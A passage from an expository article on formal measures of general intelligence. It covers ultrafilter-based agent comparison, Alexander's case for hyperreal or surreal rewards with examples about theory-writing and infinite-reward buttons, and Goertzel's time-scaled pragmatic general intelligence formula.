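The method makes some theorems easier to prove. Suppose a team acts as agent P if its first observation is an even number and as agent Q otherwise. Alexander proves that replacing both members with more intelligent agents always produces a more intelligent team. This holds because either the environments that start with an even observation form a winning group or the others do, so only one member matters and the team ranks exactly level with that member. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version of the vote based on expected rewards because it could not prove similar results for Legg and Hutter's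 measure.

### Rewards that are not real numbers

An ultrafilter can also turn an agent's list of totals into a single hyperreal number. The hyperreals extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small quantities. Two lists give the same hyperreal if they agree on a winning group of environments. Alexander (2020) says in *The Archimedean trap* that he had essentially reinvented this construction without realising it.

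He argues that rewards themselves may need such numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means any positive amount, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other amount. They therefore can't represent an endless series of improvements that never reaches a particular better outcome, if each improvement is larger than some fixed positive amount.

In one of Alexander's examples, an agent writes mathematical theories and earns more for stronger ones. The agent could start with ordinary arithmetic, then add the statement that this theory is consistent, then add the same statement about the new theory, and so on. A theory stating that all of these together are consistent is stronger than every theory in the series. If each step earned at least 0.01 more than the last, the rewards would eventually exceed any real-number reward for this strongest theory. If the strongest theory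 earned 1, the others could earn 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, but the increases would shrink towards zero.

Alexander concludes that reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent should be able to attempt such tasks. He rejects the objection that the tasks are contrived, since mathematicians also use contrived programs to prove that the halting problem is unsolvable.

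Replacing an infinite reward with a very large finite one can change which action is best, as Alexander shows with an example of two buttons. The red button always gives 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward, ω, on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and otherwise gives nothing. If the designer replaces ω with 1,000,000, the blue button eventually stops being worthwhile. After press 1,048,576, the next blue reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, and pressing red that many times would earn more. Making the blue rewards grow with the delay would solve the problem, but Alexander objects that the designer would then be building the right answer into the rewards.

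The example shows that finite rewards can distort a choice, but an agent with real-valued rewards may still be able to do the task. The rewards 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 1 rank the mathematical theories correctly, which is enough for an agent that only has to choose the strongest theory it can write. The shrinking gaps between rewards matter when the agent has to weigh an improvement against a risk or a delay.

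Infinite rewards also cause problems for AIXI. Any positive probability of receiving ω outweighs every finite reward. For every action, AIXI gives some probability to environments in which that action leads to ω, so finite rewards could matter only when the infinite parts of the actions' expected values were equal. The multiples of ω would also need a bound, because their weighted sum can diverge just as it can with ordinary rewards.

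Even ordinary infinite sums need a new definition in a number system like this. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … no longer converges to 1 in the usual sense, because 1 minus an infinitely small number is also greater than every partial sum. One could keep a separate real-valued total for each level of importance and compare the totals in order of importance, but each total would still have to converge.

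Alexander considers three number systems:

- **Formal Laurent series**, which are sums of powers of an infinitely small quantity, are fairly practical but still can't represent some tasks.
- **Hyperreal numbers** may help to prove theorems, but their dependence on a free ultrafilter makes them unsuitable for actual rewards.
- **Surreal numbers**, which include the other two systems, seem to him the most promising, though he hesitates to call them practical.

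He also suggests avoiding numerical rewards altogether by telling the agent which actions or sequences of actions are preferable.

### Goals with their own time scales

*Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010) separates goals from environments. Its "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals, using one set of weights for environments and another for the goals in each environment. The weights needn't come from the universal prior, so they can favour the environments and goals that a real system is likely to face.

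*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) restates the formula as

Π(π) = Σ_{μ, g, T} ν(μ) · w(g, μ) · τ(|T|) · V^π_{μ,g,T}

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and w(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. T is a finite run of cycles, and V is the expected total reward during that run. The factor τ is 1 if the run's length suits the goal and 0 otherwise. For example, a designer could judge a game over 100 cycles and a research project over 10,000.

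Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the total for a single run can't exceed the number of cycles in it. But the whole sum can still be infinite, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* defines the measure only when it converges. Suppose an agent earns 1 in every cycle for a goal with a time scale of ten cycles. The runs from cycle 1 to 10, 2 to 11, 3 to 12 and so on each add 10 times the same weight. If all these runs count, the sum is infinite.

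Counting only one run per goal would not always help, because the total rewards for longer goals can grow faster than their weights shrink. One solution is to average the reward per cycle in each run, and to weight each combination of environment, goal and run so that all the weights add up to at most 1. The score then can't exceed 1, and no environment needs a limit on its total reward over an endless life.

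Goertzel also proposes an "efficient" version, which divides an agent's achievement by the computing resources it uses. This version needs a minimum level of resource use as well, since the score can grow without limit as resource use approaches zero.

In *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, Altair suggests a related approach: averaging over utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones, so that a tester needn't know which one an agent has. But multiplying a utility function by 1,000 makes it count 1,000 times as much in the average, even though it still represents the same preferences. The tester therefore has to put all the utility functions on a common scale, such as 0 to 1. Fitting an unbounded utility function to this scale would change some of the agent's preferences between gambles.
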